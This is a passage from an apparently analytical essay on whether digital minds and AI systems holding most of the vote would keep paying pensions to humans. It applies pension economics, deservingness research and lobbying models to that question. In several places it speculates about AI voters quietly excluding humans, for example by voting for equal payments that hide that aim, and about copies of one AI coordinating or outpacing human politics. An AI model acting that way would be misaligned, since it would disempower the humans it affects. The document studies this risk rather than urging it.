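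Pooling looks easiest in the top row, where humans add less than 1 percent to a bill that digital minds have to pay anyway. Digital minds would also most need a pension in that case. A mind that retired to a tenth of its working speed would have to set aside the equivalent of a tenth of its running costs to fund a retirement as long as its career. At a thousandth of its working speed, it would need to set aside only 0.1 percent, and few minds would want a tax-funded scheme.

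Applying the same rules to everyone would not settle what humans receive. If the scheme paid each member the same amount, enough for a mind running at a thousandth of working speed, humans would add almost nothing to the total cost, but each would get 0.05 a year, a 900th of what they need. If it paid each member according to need, humans would get 900 times as much as anyone else. Payers who wanted to leave humans out could vote for equal payments without saying that this was their aim.

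If later workers refused to support any generation that had cut humans off, payers in the top row who stopped paying humans would risk a pension of 5 a year to save 0.045. But digital minds could keep the contract among themselves and leave humans out. Assadi accepts that the existing system of property lasts only if AI systems would lose more than they gained by switching to another, but changing pension rules might take a single vote.

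Humans would be better placed if digital minds joined a pension scheme that already covered humans, because excluding humans would then take a deliberate decision. It would also help if the payers found it hard to distinguish humans from digital minds. Filan said he would count a digital copy of a human as a human. Uploads who saw themselves that way might hesitate to write a rule excluding humans, but AI systems that had never been human would not have that difficulty.

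This support would sustain human pensions only if most digital voters expected to lose their earning power, could not save enough to live on afterwards, and preferred a common scheme to a slightly cheaper one of their own. Uploads who want to keep running at near working speed in retirement are the voters most likely to meet these conditions. Hanson's uploads wear out, as the argument requires, but by his figures they could retire on savings from a 37-day career.

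## Children who vote for their parents' pensions

Workers also have a reason to vote for pensions because their parents draw them. A pension gives the parents more to live on and saves the children some of the cost of supporting them. Neither motive depends on the worker expecting a pension, so a digital payer could share both if it had human parents.

### The old and the low-paid

Unlike Bohn's model, the economist Guido Tabellini's *A Positive Theory of Social Security* (1990) assumes that parents and children care about each other, but too weakly for either ever to give the other money. In every period, everyone alive votes on the pension tax, and the result doesn't bind later voters. Workers pay the tax in proportion to their wages, while every pensioner gets the same amount. The scheme therefore moves money from rich families to poor ones as well as from young to old, and the parents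 of a low earner can gain much more than the low earner pays.

A small electorate shows how this produces a majority. Five pensioners have two working children each, and siblings earn the same. A 10 percent tax raises 100, so each pensioner receives 20. Suppose children value money their parents receive a quarter as much as their own, and parents value their children's money half as much as their own.

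| Wage of each child | Tax each child pays | Value to each child of the parent's 20 | Children's votes | Parent's vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 3 | 5 | for | for |
| 45 | 4.5 | 5 | for | for |
| 80 | 8 | 5 | against | for |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | against | for |
| 245 | 24.5 | 5 | against | against |

The tax passes with eight votes out of fifteen, from four low-paid workers and four pensioners. The richest pensioner's two children together pay 49 in tax, which matters more to that parent than a pension of 20.

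None of these workers would give their parents money privately, because giving 1 would be worth only 0.25 to them. But the worker on 30 would vote for the pension, because it costs that worker 3 and gives the parent 20, which the worker values at 5. A sibling and four other families pay the rest. If all ten workers earned the same, each would pay 10 for something worth 5 to them, and all would vote against. Tabellini's result therefore depends on unequal wages.

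The low-paid workers gain in the same period they pay, so they don't need a later generation to repay them. Unlike the workers in Boldrin and Rustichini's game, they would vote for the tax even if the next generation were certain to abolish it. So even if low-paid human workers knew when digital minds would take over the payments, they could keep voting for their parents' pensions until the last election they could decide.

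### Evidence from 63 countries

Tabellini's (2000) model predicts larger pension schemes where more of the population is old and where pre-tax incomes are more unequal. He tested these predictions on social security and welfare spending in 63 countries between 1978 and 1982. Spending ranged from 0.03 percent of GNP in Peru to 21.7 percent in Belgium. He measured inequality as the ratio of the income of the richest fifth of the population to that of the poorest two fifths.

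Age had a large effect on spending. With inequality held constant, a country with one percentage point more people over 65 spent about 1.1 percent of GNP more on these programmes, and their share of government spending was 2.9 percentage points higher. Inequality had a smaller effect: a rise of one in the income ratio, which averaged 3.8, went with a share of government spending 1.6 points higher, but the estimated effect on spending as a share of GNP was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. More unequal countries spent less overall, but they also had fewer old people, and the positive link between inequality and spending appears only when Tabellini controls for age.

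The age result is weak evidence of family feeling, because Browning's self-interested voters would also choose a larger pension in an older country. Inequality separates the two explanations better, but the evidence for its effect is weaker. Among the 17 industrialized countries, which have many of the largest schemes, neither age nor inequality had a significant effect, which Tabellini attributed to the small sample. He also found that being a democracy made no difference, which is awkward for a theory about voting.

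In his conclusion, he wrote that if the government could also pay an equal sum to every young person, all the young would vote against the pension and share the tax revenue among themselves. Low-paid young people therefore support pensions only when they have no other way to take money from the rich. Low-paid digital minds could vote for the same equal payment, and they would have no parents who would lose a pension.

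### Taking over a family duty

In Tabellini's model, a parent's pension saves the children no money, because they would have given the parent nothing anyway. But in a September 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 26 percent of American adults with a living parent aged 65 or over had given such a parent financial support in the past year. The United States already pays pensions, and the share would probably be higher without them. Affectionate children give when their parents have little to spend, so they should give less when a pension arrives. *Do public pensions crowd out private transfers to the elderly* traces this reasoning to the economist Gary Becker in 1974.

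*When the State Mirrors the Family* (Galasso and Profeta, 2018) models how pensions relieve children of their duty to support their parents. In the model, children owe their parents a share of their income, and those who inherit family land owe more. A large enough pension cancels the debt. Where families split the land equally, most voters inherit some and owe a lot, so they want a generous pension to replace what they owe. Where one child inherits everything, most voters owe little and prefer a basic pension.

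The historical pattern fits this explanation. Across 87 countries, those with a tradition of equal inheritance introduced pensions almost 20 years later on average. In the 54 countries with benefit data, pensions replaced about 72 percent of an average earner's previous wages, and the rate was 29 percentage points higher in countries with equal inheritance than in the others. Finland, which had equal inheritance, replaces 79 percent, while Denmark, Norway and Sweden, which did not, replace 51, 65 and 68 percent. Americans whose ancestors came from countries with equal inheritance also want the government to do more for the old than other Americans do, but they do not support welfare in general any more than others.

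An earlier version by Galasso and Profeta (2011) divided countries by whether family ties were strong or weak. French law and custom made adults responsible for their elderly parents, while English adults had no legal duty and mostly helped when their parents fell into poverty. Countries with strong ties ended up with generous pensions linked to earnings, and countries with weak ties ended up with a flat safety net. The link is loose, since in the 2018 study family rules, continent and income per head together account for only about a quarter of the differences in how much of a worker's wage the pension replaces.

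Family ties may still shape how people vote. In *Lessons for an ageing society* (2004), Galasso and Profeta suggest that in Italy and Spain, where many adult children live with their parents, those households may strengthen support for pensions as the population ages. Other evidence shows affection working in the opposite direction, from old to young. *Family matters* found that older adults who thought their young relatives were struggling gave more support to policies and parties that favour the young, and found no strong evidence that they were trying to insure themselves. The subtitle of Rattsø and Sørensen's *Grey power and public budgets* (2010) is "Family altruism helps children, but not the elderly". If they are right, children's affection may be a weaker support for pensions than Tabellini assumed.

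### Uploads and their relatives

In the table above, AI systems without human parents would value the pension at zero, so even the lowest-paid would vote against it. They would also have no family duty for the state to take over.

Uploads do have human relatives, but only a tiny share of humans would be related to one. Suppose developers scan 1,000 people and copy them until there are 8 trillion uploads, and each original has 20 close living relatives, with no overlaps. The payers would then have 20,000 close human relatives in total, or one in every 400,000 of the 8 billion humans. Further copying doesn't change the number, because all copies of a person have the same relatives. In his interview with MIT IDE, Hanson expected most uploads to be copies of "the best few hundred humans", which would make the number smaller still.

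Scanning more people would help more than making more copies of those already scanned. If developers scanned 80 million people, or 1 percent of humanity, up to a fifth of all humans would have a close relative among the uploads. For every human to have one, developers would have to scan at least 400 million people, and the employers in Hanson's scenario would have no reason to pay for that.

Uploads with human relatives would vote for a general pension if the only alternative were no support at all. At the figures used earlier, the pension would cost each payer 0.045 a year out of a wage of 100 and bring that payer's 20 relatives a total of 900, because 8 trillion others would also pay. Even slight affection for those relatives would therefore justify voting for it.

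But uploads could help their relatives for far less. If the 8 billion copies of each original shared the 900 equally, each copy would pay about a ten-millionth of one unit, 400,000 times less than the tax. Eighteen copies could even support all 20 relatives by themselves, since an upload that earns 100 and spends 50 on its running costs has 50 to spare. Uploads could also vote for a pension that covered only the 20,000 listed relatives. Either way, the other humans would get nothing.

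A public pension would bring just as little relief from family duties. In Galasso and Profeta's 2018 model, similar siblings share responsibility for a parent, so each owes less when there are more of them. Copies of the same person would be like siblings, and a court that held them responsible for their mother could divide the bill among 8 billion, so each would owe almost nothing.

Human voters rarely have such a cheap alternative, because nearly every old person is somebody's parent, aunt or neighbour. Restricting pensions to voters' relatives would therefore exclude few people and save little. Low-paid workers would also lose by supporting their parents directly. The worker on 30 in the earlier example would pay 10 to cover half of a parent's 20, instead of 3 in tax. The worker on 245 would save money by paying the 10 directly, and uploads with a few well-loved relatives would all be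 in that worker's position.

The uploads would also have to share the vote with any AI systems. Pensioners cast a third of the votes in the example, but here humans would cast only 0.1 percent, so almost half of all digital minds would have to support the pension. If AI systems made up more than about half of the payers, even unanimous support from uploads would not be enough on its own to win the vote.

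### How long the ties would last

An upload running at a thousand times human speed that called its mother every Sunday would wait about 19 years of its own time between calls. It would have to slow down to human speed to talk to her, so in a half-hour call it would give up 500 hours of its own time, or about six weeks of twelve-hour working days. In a career lasting a century of its own time, it would make about five calls. No human has kept up a relationship on those terms, so we can only guess how much affection would survive.

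Employers could prevent some of this drifting apart by making each new worker from the original scan. That worker would remember seeing its family a few days ago, even if other copies had been working for centuries, but it would lack any skills those copies had learned since the scan. A short-lived copy of an upload that had already worked for 60 subjective years would instead remember last living near its mother 60 years earlier.

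If the em era were as short as Hanson thinks it may be, most of the 20 relatives would probably still be alive when it ended. But a pension scheme has to last much longer. After 80 calendar years, nearly everyone the original knew would be dead, and uploads would have no memories of the humans then drawing pensions. Some of those humans would be descendants of the original's relatives, but being related to a great-grandniece it has never met gives an upload only a weak reason to pay a tax.

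### Friends, adopted children and companions

Digital minds might form new ties to humans, and AI systems could do this as easily as uploads. Friendship could reach far more humans than kinship does. If every human had five digital friends who had no other human friend, every human would have a tie to the electorate, and a pension for friends would cover everyone. But those friends would number 40 billion, or 0.5 percent of the digital voters. To win an election on friendship alone, each human would need about 500 such friends. Spending an hour a week with each would take 500 hours, far more than the 168 hours in a week.

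Digital minds could spend less time on each friendship, or one mind could have many human friends, but the second option would leave fewer friendly voters and make the vote harder to win. Speed is also a problem, because a friend who thinks a thousand times faster would have to slow down, as the upload does for its mother, or wait what feels like hours between sentences.

Digital minds paid to keep humans company would also be too few to protect pensions with their own votes. If every human had one such companion with a vote, the companions would make up 0.1 percent of the electorate. If humans used their pensions to pay these companions, the companions would also have a financial interest in those pensions, as nursing homes do today. This might make them more vocal than their numbers suggest, but they would still need the votes of digital minds that had never met a human.

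Adoption could create something closer to kinship. A family might raise an AI system as a child, and the system might come to care about its parents or feel a duty to look after them. But copying would cause the same problem as it does for uploads. If developers raised 1,000 systems in human homes and made 8 billion copies of each, only 1,000 families would have a child among the voters. Adopted minds would support a general pension only if humans raised hundreds of millions of different ones and the copies kept caring about families they remembered only from before they were copied.

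## Repayment for past work

Some workers may support pensions because they think they owe the old something. People can owe money to strangers, so digital minds could feel indebted to humans they have never met, without having human parents or expecting a human old age. Humans built the first digital minds and the computers they run on, and produced much of the knowledge they use. That seems like a good reason to think digital minds owe them a pension.

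Economists treat pensions as repayment of a loan, since the old paid for the schooling of today's workers. The debt has a set amount and ends when the workers have repaid it. Sociologists say people think the old deserve support because they worked. This belief sets no fixed amount, but it depends on how the payers see the recipients.

### Pensions as repayment for schooling

Children cannot pay for their own schooling, and few lenders will accept a child's future wages as security. Parents could lend the money, but a child cannot make a binding promise to repay it in thirty years. Becker, Murphy and Spenkuch (2011) suggest in *Good Samaritans, Rotten Parent Theorem, Old Age, and Investment in Human Capital* that parents may respond by shaping their children's preferences so that the children later want to help them. Developers might similarly train gratitude into a digital mind.

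Governments can enforce the repayment through taxes. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *The Family and the State*, argued that the welfare state took over exchanges that families used to arrange among themselves. The first people taxed to fund public schools pay for an education they never had. If they are also the first pensioners, who contributed little to the pension scheme, their pensions can make up for the school tax.

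Boldrin and Montes (2004) worked out how large the payments should be in *The Intergenerational State*. Suppose that 100 adults pay 10 each to educate 100 pupils, and that money invested for a generation doubles. The pupils then owe 2,000, or 20 each, which they repay through a pension tax to the people who paid for their schooling. If there are only 80 pupils, the adults should still invest 1,000, or 12.5 for each pupil, and each pupil should later repay 25. The pension depends on the market return and on what the pensioners spent on schooling, but not directly on how much the former pupils earn.

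In *Assessing the Efficiency of Public Education and Pensions*, Boldrin and Montes (2002) measured how close Spain comes to this by calculating two rates for people born in different years. One is the interest people pay, through pension contributions, on the schooling they received. The other is the return they get, through their pensions, on the taxes they paid for other people's schooling. If the two sides matched perfectly, both rates would equal the market return, which in Spain has been about 7 percent after inflation. Each cell gives the interest paid, then the return received, in percent a year.

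| Year of birth | Population structure stays the same | Population ages, spending per person stays the same | Population ages, taxes per person stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | 7.56 / 6.89 | 7.57 / 7.31 | 7.65 / 6.98 |
| 1974 | 7.35 / 6.90 | 7.47 / 7.87 | 7.43 / 5.03 |
| 1990 | 6.17 / 6.59 | 7.46 / 7.95 | 5.90 / 4.77 |

The match is close in the first two columns. In the last column, people born in 1974 pay 7.43 percent on their own schooling but earn 5.03 percent on the schooling they paid for. All the figures assume that Spain's rules of the 1990s applied throughout everyone's life, which Boldrin and Montes acknowledge is false.

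The American accounts match less well. *The Development of Public Transfers in the US* (Bommier, Lee and colleagues, 2004) compared the taxes each generation paid with the benefits it received from public schools, Social Security and Medicare, the public health insurance for the old, using an interest rate of 3 percent. People born between 1928 and 1942 lost more than 5 percent of their lifetime earnings by paying for better schooling than they had received, mostly for the large generation born after the Second World War. Their pensions and health care more or less repaid them. But people born before 1880 paid for schools and got too little back, while those born between 1880 and 1930 received significantly more than they had paid for education. The published version of the study, *Who Wins and Who Loses* (Bommier, Lee and colleagues, 2010), found that every generation born from 1950 to 2050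 gains overall.

A rough match does not show that voters think of pensions as repayment. Boldrin and Montes say they know of no country whose laws organize the welfare state on this principle. Pension contributions are usually a percentage of wages and are not clearly linked to how much public education the worker received. The theory is mainly a recommendation, and digital voters could ignore it as easily as human voters do.

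### How much digital minds would owe

One argument for pensions is that they repay the old for educating the young. Nobody can buy a share in a child's future wages, so adults who pay for schools have no other way to collect a return. A company that trains an AI system needs no pension while it can own the system and sell its work. If the system later gained the right to keep its wages, the investors would lose their return and be in much the same position as people who had paid for schools, but most humans would not be among those investors.

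Most humans contributed to the development of digital minds through their taxes or unpaid work. Their taxes funded public research and the schools that taught the engineers, and they wrote much of the text that developers used as training data.

The first is an engineer who designed computer chips for 25 years before digital minds took over the work. Her employer paid her for the chips, which weakens what seems to be the strongest claim. In Boldrin and Montes's scheme, a pension repays people for the taxes they paid to educate others, not for work they did for a wage. Any shares she owns give her an income separate from a pension.

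The second is a bus driver who never worked in AI. He paid the same kinds of taxes, so if he paid as much as the engineer, he has the same claim. The exchange account therefore covers more people than it first appears to, since almost every adult who paid taxes before the change is owed repayment.

The third is a child born ten years after digital minds took over. She never earned a wage or paid for anyone's schooling, so nobody owes her anything under this account. People who have never worked would soon be the majority. In a population with equal numbers at every age up to 85, where people start work at 20, about 76 percent have worked when the change comes. That share falls to 53 percent after 20 years, 29 percent after 40 years, and zero after 65 years.

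The child could inherit her parents' claim, as heirs inherit other debts owed to their parents. But sharing the claim among more people would not make it larger, and if her parents had already drawn their pensions, little of it would remain.

Repaying the cost of uploads' schooling would give each human very little. Suppose developers copy 1,000 people whose schooling cost $200,000 each, and the debt doubles before repayment. The uploads then owe $400 million, or five cents for each of 8 billion humans. Making more copies of the same people does not raise the total, just as a larger class of pupils would share the same bill in Boldrin and Montes's example.

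An upload might accept that it owes more than the cost of its schooling plus a market return, since its whole career rests on that schooling. Humans would then in effect hold a share in its earnings instead of a loan, and each copy would owe part of its wage. Boldrin and Montes's theory does not support this larger claim, because its lenders receive only the market return.

### Three objections to the debt

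A digital mind could reply that it never asked to be created, and that its makers chose to create it for their own benefit and so should not expect it to repay them. Human children do not ask for birth or schooling either, yet they pay pension taxes as adults. But they also benefit from their schooling. In Boldrin and Montes's model, schooling raises a worker's wage by enough to cover the repayment, so a pupil who understood the terms would have agreed to them.

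Humans could therefore argue that digital minds owe something for the training and equipment that let them earn a living, though not for existing. The argument is stronger the more they gain from these. If digital minds earn twice what they cost to run, they can afford to repay something. Most of Hanson's uploads would have little to repay with, because the benefit of their training goes mainly to whoever buys their work or owns the computers, and many of those owners are human.

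Digital minds could also claim repayment, because the first AI systems will have worked for years without wages and the principle that past work deserves repayment applies to them as much as to humans. Suppose that a billion systems worked unpaid for ten years, each producing 50 a year more than it cost to run. Humans would owe them 500 billion. A pension of 45 for each of 8 billion humans costs 360 billion a year, so the debt would cancel about 17 months of pensions, or about 139 years if there had been 100 billion systems.

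Most humans could reply that they don't owe this debt, because the owners of the systems took the profits and most other people got little more than cheaper services. They could also reply that the voters may not be the ones who are owed, since the models that worked unpaid may have been retired long before digital minds could vote. This second reply is weaker against digital minds than it would be against people, because a later copy of the same system might remember the unpaid work or regard itself as the worker who did it. The first reply is better, but it gives voters a reason to take the money from rich humans, who would be the most obvious source of pensions for poor humans if digital minds stopped paying.

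The last objection is that the digital minds' debt to humans would end. Each human generation gains a new claim by paying for the schooling of the next, so the exchange continues indefinitely. But humans would pay to train only the first digital minds. Those minds would train their successors, who would be in debt to them, so humans would have no new claims to replace the old ones.

If the unpaid human contribution was worth $10 trillion, the debt would grow to about $76 trillion in thirty years at 7 percent a year. Paying every human a pension of $20,000 a year would cost $160 trillion annually, enough to clear the debt in less than six months. Even if the contribution was worth ten times as much, repayment would take less than six years.

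Economists have also described how such repayments among humans could end. In *The Intergenerational Welfare State* (2013), the pension compensates people who paid for education, and no generation loses while the scheme starts. If one generation's education also benefits the next, the government can phase out pensions.

Humans could answer that the debt would grow much faster in a fast-growing economy. If capital returned 50 percent a year, $10 trillion would become about $577 trillion in ten years. The annual interest would then be $288 trillion, more than the pensions cost, so paying the pensions would never clear the debt. But voters are likely to reject a debt that has grown because nobody paid it, especially when the creditors are a shrinking group with almost no votes.

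Humans might also argue that digital minds owe them a continuing debt for using their languages, mathematics and laws, but nobody today pays a pension to the descendants of the people who invented algebra. A child who has done nothing for digital minds would have to rely on them believing that she deserves support anyway.

### Who seems to deserve support

People seem to see the elderly as highly deserving because of their previous contributions to society, according to the European Social Survey's (2023) summary of interviews with about 44,000 people in 23 countries. Respondents rated how far the government should be responsible for the elderly on a scale from 0 to 10, and no country's average was below 7. Average ratings of pensioners' living standards lay between 2 and 7, so support was high even in countries where people thought pensioners lived fairly well.

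The old also do well in comparison with other groups. In an article first published in 2006, the sociologist Wim van Oorschot (2016) found that Europeans put old people and the sick and disabled at the top, unemployed people well below them and immigrants much lower still. He explains such judgements by five criteria:

- Control: people have more sympathy for those who could not avoid needing help.
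- Attitude: they prefer recipients who are grateful and cooperative.
- Reciprocity: they prefer those who have contributed or will contribute later.
- Identity: they prefer people they see as their own kind.
- Need: they give more readily to those who have little.

Today's pensioners usually do well on all five, so we can't tell from their high rank how much reciprocity contributes. Workers may also judge the old more kindly because they expect to grow old themselves and many have old parents.

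At least at first, humans among digital minds would not be seen as responsible for their need, since nobody can be blamed for being slower than a machine. Anyone who refused an upgrade that restored their earning power might lose sympathy, much as unemployed people who turn down jobs do now.

Not all humans would need help. Those without property clearly would, but in Hanson's scenario humans are rich as a group and most digital workers are poor. A worker with little to spare might not see why an idle human should receive 45 a year when a retired digital mind can live on a nine-hundredth of that.

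Attitude is the criterion humans could influence most. Digital minds might remember it if humans had recently opposed giving them the vote, and humans who had campaigned for them could expect more goodwill.

The engineer and the bus driver both do well under reciprocity. The engineer may do better, because digital voters who judge people by their past work are likely to notice someone who helped build them, even though the exchange account treats the two alike. The child born later has not worked and has no prospect of working.

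The child's best precedent is the treatment of sick and disabled people. Many have never been able to work, yet Europeans consider them far more deserving of support than the unemployed. They are in need and have little control over it, which can apparently make up for a lack of contributions. If digital voters believed that no effort could make humans employable, they might support the child for life, and her children too.

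But people do not usually think of the sick and disabled as outsiders. They often think of immigrants that way, and immigrants come last in van Oorschot's ranking. Immigrants might rank low for other reasons, such as a belief that they have contributed less. In *The inevitable deservingness gap*, Reeskens and van der Meer (2019) tried to separate the effect of a claimant's foreign origin from other criteria that might explain the gap. They call the penalty for being an immigrant "insurmountable" in their subtitle. If digital minds judged outsiders in the same way, a human who had worked, needed help and was grateful for it would still lose support for being human.

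This may make identity the most important criterion, because it is the one that no human could meet by working or behaving well. It would count against both the engineer and the child, whereas a lack of past work would count only against the child.

The comparison with immigrants is imperfect. Immigrants join an existing society, while humans would be the older inhabitants, and digital minds might think this gave humans a special standing. Voters who think immigrants less deserving than natives can also still want them to have some benefits. And the evidence comes from human voters, whose suspicion of outsiders AI systems might not share.

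Less encouragingly, van Oorschot also found that people are choosier about whom they help in poorer countries, in countries with less unemployment, and where they trust each other and the state less. Hanson's uploads would be poor, and almost all would have work. Van Oorschot found no link between how choosy people are and the type or cost of their country's welfare system, so digital voters who inherited a generous pension system from humans would not necessarily become generous themselves.

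Uploads who still thought of themselves as human might not treat humans as outsiders, so shared identity, the criterion that counts most heavily against humans among AI systems, could count in their favour among uploads. The electorate's attitude would then depend on how many voters had once been human.

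## Lobbying and the votes of the old

A group can win public money from people who feel nothing for it and never expect to join it. Farmers are a few percent of the population in most rich countries, and governments there have long subsidized them, but many poor countries, where farmers were numerous, taxed them. In 1983 Gary Becker used this contrast to support a model in which groups compete by spending money and effort on political pressure. If he was right, being a small minority might help humans.

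### Why a few can take from many

Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (1999), in *Social Security in Theory and Practice (I)*, set out a later version of this model for pensions. The young spend Y on lobbying and persuasion, and the old spend O. The total that the young pay and the old receive is

T = F(O/Y)

The transfer T rises when the old spend more on political pressure relative to the young. F stands for whatever turns that pressure into policy, such as an election, a committee or a dictator.

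How hard payers fight a tax depends partly on how much it costs them. In Becker's model they lose more than the government collects, because some of them work less to avoid the tax. This extra loss per unit collected is usually approximated as proportional to the tax rate. With 1,000 payers for each human, the rate is 0.045 percent instead of 15 percent, so the extra loss per unit is about 330 times smaller.

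In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave a reason why the payers might not fight the pension. Every payer gains from a tax cut, including those who did nothing to bring it about, so each would rather leave the campaigning to others. A payer earning $50,000 a year would save only $22.50 if the human pension were abolished, too little to justify even a small effort. Each human would lose $22,500, so humans have much more reason to organize, even though the total at stake is the same for both sides.

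Copying could weaken this protection. If the 8 trillion payers were copies of 1,000 people, abolishing the pension would save each set of copies 360 million a year in the units used earlier, or the wages of 3.6 million workers. Copies that trusted one another could pay one copy to study the budget and campaign for all of them. Each set would still be tempted to leave the work to the other 999, but 1,000 delegates are few enough to meet and agree on how to share it. The same applies to AI systems copied from a few models, if each copy cares about what the others gain.

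### Time and a single cause

Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin's own theory is that political pressure takes time, and retired people have more time. They estimated that older Americans had 61 percent more leisure than younger adults. In *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, they also model workers as splitting their political effort between their age group and their occupation, while retired people put all of it into their age group. A nurse, for example, may lobby over hospital pay as well as pensions. When *Fortune* magazine asked 329 Washington insiders in 1997 to rate 120 lobbies, they put the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) first.

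The lobbying theory explains why so many pensions go only to people who stop working, which the voting models leave puzzling. Between 1939 and 1959, an American retiree who earned a dollar more than a low limit lost the whole pension. If the old simply win elections, it is odd that they accept such a rule. But a lobby that relies on its members' free time benefits when they stay out of work, and few members would give up a wage just to help the lobby, so it gains from a rule that ties the pension to retirement. Consistent with this, larger pension schemes tend to have stronger incentives to retire.

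The theory also relies on the young putting up little resistance because they expect to draw a pension themselves. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin expect other low-paid groups to meet much more opposition, because few high earners ever join them. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* attributes the success of the old to their lower productivity "and/or" the fact that nearly everyone will probably grow old, whereas few people change their race, sex or even occupation. Humans would have the lower productivity, but the digital minds paying their pensions would not expect to become old humans. The "and/or" leaves open how much each factor matters.

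### What parties can gain from a small group

In Bohn's simplest case, workers vote only on the tax. Models of probabilistic voting assume that voters also care about other things, such as a candidate's character or party loyalty, so a better offer makes someone more likely, but not certain, to vote for a party. Parties look for the policy that wins the most votes, and a minority counts because some of its members might switch. In *The Future of Social Security*, Gonzalez-Eiras and Niepelt added this kind of voting to a standard model of overlapping generations and found that pensions arise even if voters feel no affection for the old, cannot bind later voters and do not punish generations that refuse to pay.

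A simplified version shows why. A group's political weight is its size times its responsiveness, meaning how many of its members switch votes for a given gain or loss. Suppose there are n recipients and k payers for each one. Responsiveness is r for recipients and p for payers, and an extra unit of money is worth v to a recipient and u to a payer. If a party raises the tax on each payer by one unit, each recipient gets k units, and the party's votes change as follows:

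- votes gained from recipients: n × r × k × v
- votes lost among payers: k × n × p × u

Both lines contain k × n, so the sizes of the two groups cancel out. The party gains by raising the tax as long as r × v exceeds p × u. Recipients with no other income value money highly, so the first unit of tax wins votes even when payers far outnumber them. If the value of extra money is inversely proportional to income, the party stops raising the tax when the pension divided by the payer's after-tax income equals r divided by p, so equally responsive groups would end up with equal incomes.

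The small human share of the vote therefore matters less for pensions than for some other issues. With 0.1 percent of the votes, humans would need to be about 1,000 times as responsive as payers to have the same political weight on an issue where each digital mind stood to lose as much as each human stood to gain, such as whether to use a river for drinking water or for cooling computers. They could win a pension while being far less responsive, because its cost is spread over about 1,000 payers for each human. To win a pension of 45 when payers have almost 100 after tax, humans would need to be only 45 percent as responsive as payers.

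Of economists' explanations for pensions, this one therefore seems to suit a closed group best, because it doesn't require family ties, gratitude or payers who expect to become recipients. Copying more payers wouldn't hurt humans, since each payer would pay less. But weighting votes by speed, as Hanson suggested, would cut a human's weight by another factor of 1,000, and the pension of equally responsive humans would fall from 100 to about 0.1.

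The algebra assumes that payers react in proportion to what they lose, and with such a small minority that assumption has to hold almost exactly. Each human has only one vote, however much the pension matters to them. If humans were evenly split between two parties, a party that promised them a pension could gain at most the other half of their votes, or 0.05 percent of the electorate. It would lose as many votes if one digital voter in 2,000 switched sides because it objected to paying humans at all. American retirees have a fifth of the votes, so the same promise could win a party up to 10 percent of the electorate, enough to outweigh a good deal of resentment.

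Humans would also lose their influence if they always voted for the same party. If one party proposed abolishing the pension and every human voted for the other, neither party would gain by offering humans more. Humans would do best if both parties competed for their votes, which is likely only if most digital voters do not care much about the pension either way.

### How Social Security made older Americans more active

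In the 1950s, when Social Security pensions were modest and reached only some of the old, older Americans took part in politics less than younger people. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues in *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of her book *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), that the programme's growth helped to raise their participation. It gave older people an income and free time, made their living standards depend visibly on the government, and turned a varied set of people into a group that parties and lobbies could appeal to. According to her *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, they overtook younger people in voting, donating and contacting officials in the early 1980s.

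By the 1990s, older Americans were clearly more politically active than younger ones. Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, reports that people over 65 were 7 percent more likely to vote in 1996 than those aged 35 to 64, and 27 percent more likely than those under 35. Twelve percent of people over 65 gave money to campaigns, compared with 9 percent of those aged 35 to 64 and 3 percent of those under 35. In a 1990 survey, people over 65 reported more than 12 hours of free time a day, while people aged 35 to 49 reported five. In 1981, 81 percent of people over 65 closely followed news about Social Security, compared with 54 percent of younger adults.

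The pattern among the old themselves suggests that these differences came from the pension rather than from age or habit. Richer people are usually more active in politics, but richer retirees were less likely to write to officials about Social Security, and both voting and donating over the issue fell off among the richest. Retirees in the poorest two fifths got over 80 percent of their income from the programme, while those in the richest fifth got 18 percent. The evidence is thin, since only 235 retired people answered the questions about political participation, and few of them had written a letter. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* adds some support by finding that the expansion of a social programme brought more elderly people to the polls.

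Older Americans' political activity seems to have protected Social Security. When the Reagan administration tried in 1981 to cut pensions for early retirees and delay increases for inflation, older people wrote to Congress in large numbers and politicians soon dropped the proposals. But two years later Congress began taxing some pensions and scheduled a rise in the normal pension age from 65 to 67, which mainly affected people who had not yet retired.

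Campbell's contrasting case is welfare for the poor. Applicants had to answer personal questions from caseworkers and depend on the caseworkers' discretion, and the experience made them less active in politics than would be expected from their incomes. Congress ended their legal entitlement to benefits in the 1990s. Humans might therefore defend a pension more actively if it paid everyone by a fixed formula than if each applicant had to prove need to a digital official.

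Humans living among digital minds, though, could not make up for their small numbers by being more politically active. If every human voted and only half of the digital minds did, the human share of the vote would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Letters and donations can count for more than votes, but that depends on whether human time and money still bring influence.

### Faster opponents and hired advocates

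Free time would no longer give old humans a political advantage. A digital mind running at a thousand times human speed lives through 24,000 hours in a calendar day, while a human is awake for about 16. If there were 1,000 such minds for each human, they could match humanity's total waking hours by spending 21 seconds on politics in each year of their own time. They could also make copies that did nothing but campaign.

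The speed of digital minds matters even if they are too busy to campaign. Campbell's letter-writers had time to react because Congress worked at their pace. A protest that took three weeks to organize would last about 57 years for legislators running a thousand times faster, who could vote on the pension long before the letters arrived.

Humans would need advocates who worked at digital speed, and they could afford to hire them. If each human gave 1 percent of a pension of 45, the 3.6 billion a year raised would pay 36 million digital minds a wage of 100. Each advocate would also help fund the pensions, but abolishing them would save it only 0.045 a year and could cost it a job worth more than 2,000 times as much. Its loyalty might be weaker if it could easily find other work.

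Payers could match the whole campaign by giving 0.00045 each, also 1 percent of what they had at stake. By Olson's argument they might fail to organize, and humans would have the advantage only while that lasted. A lobby funded from pensions would also lose its budget if a vote ended the pensions, unless its members owned property. A digital majority could also limit political donations by humans. If today's payers did the same to the old, they would be restricting a lobby they may later want to use themselves.

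### Whether states support people they do not need

Some writers doubt that lobbying, or even voting, is what makes governments look after people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need them. Citizens do the work, pay the taxes and staff the army and the civil service, and they can strike, refuse orders or revolt. If AI systems took over these roles, elections might continue, but governments would have much less reason to respond to citizens. The argument covers a world where only humans vote. If digital minds voted too, humans would also lose their majority.

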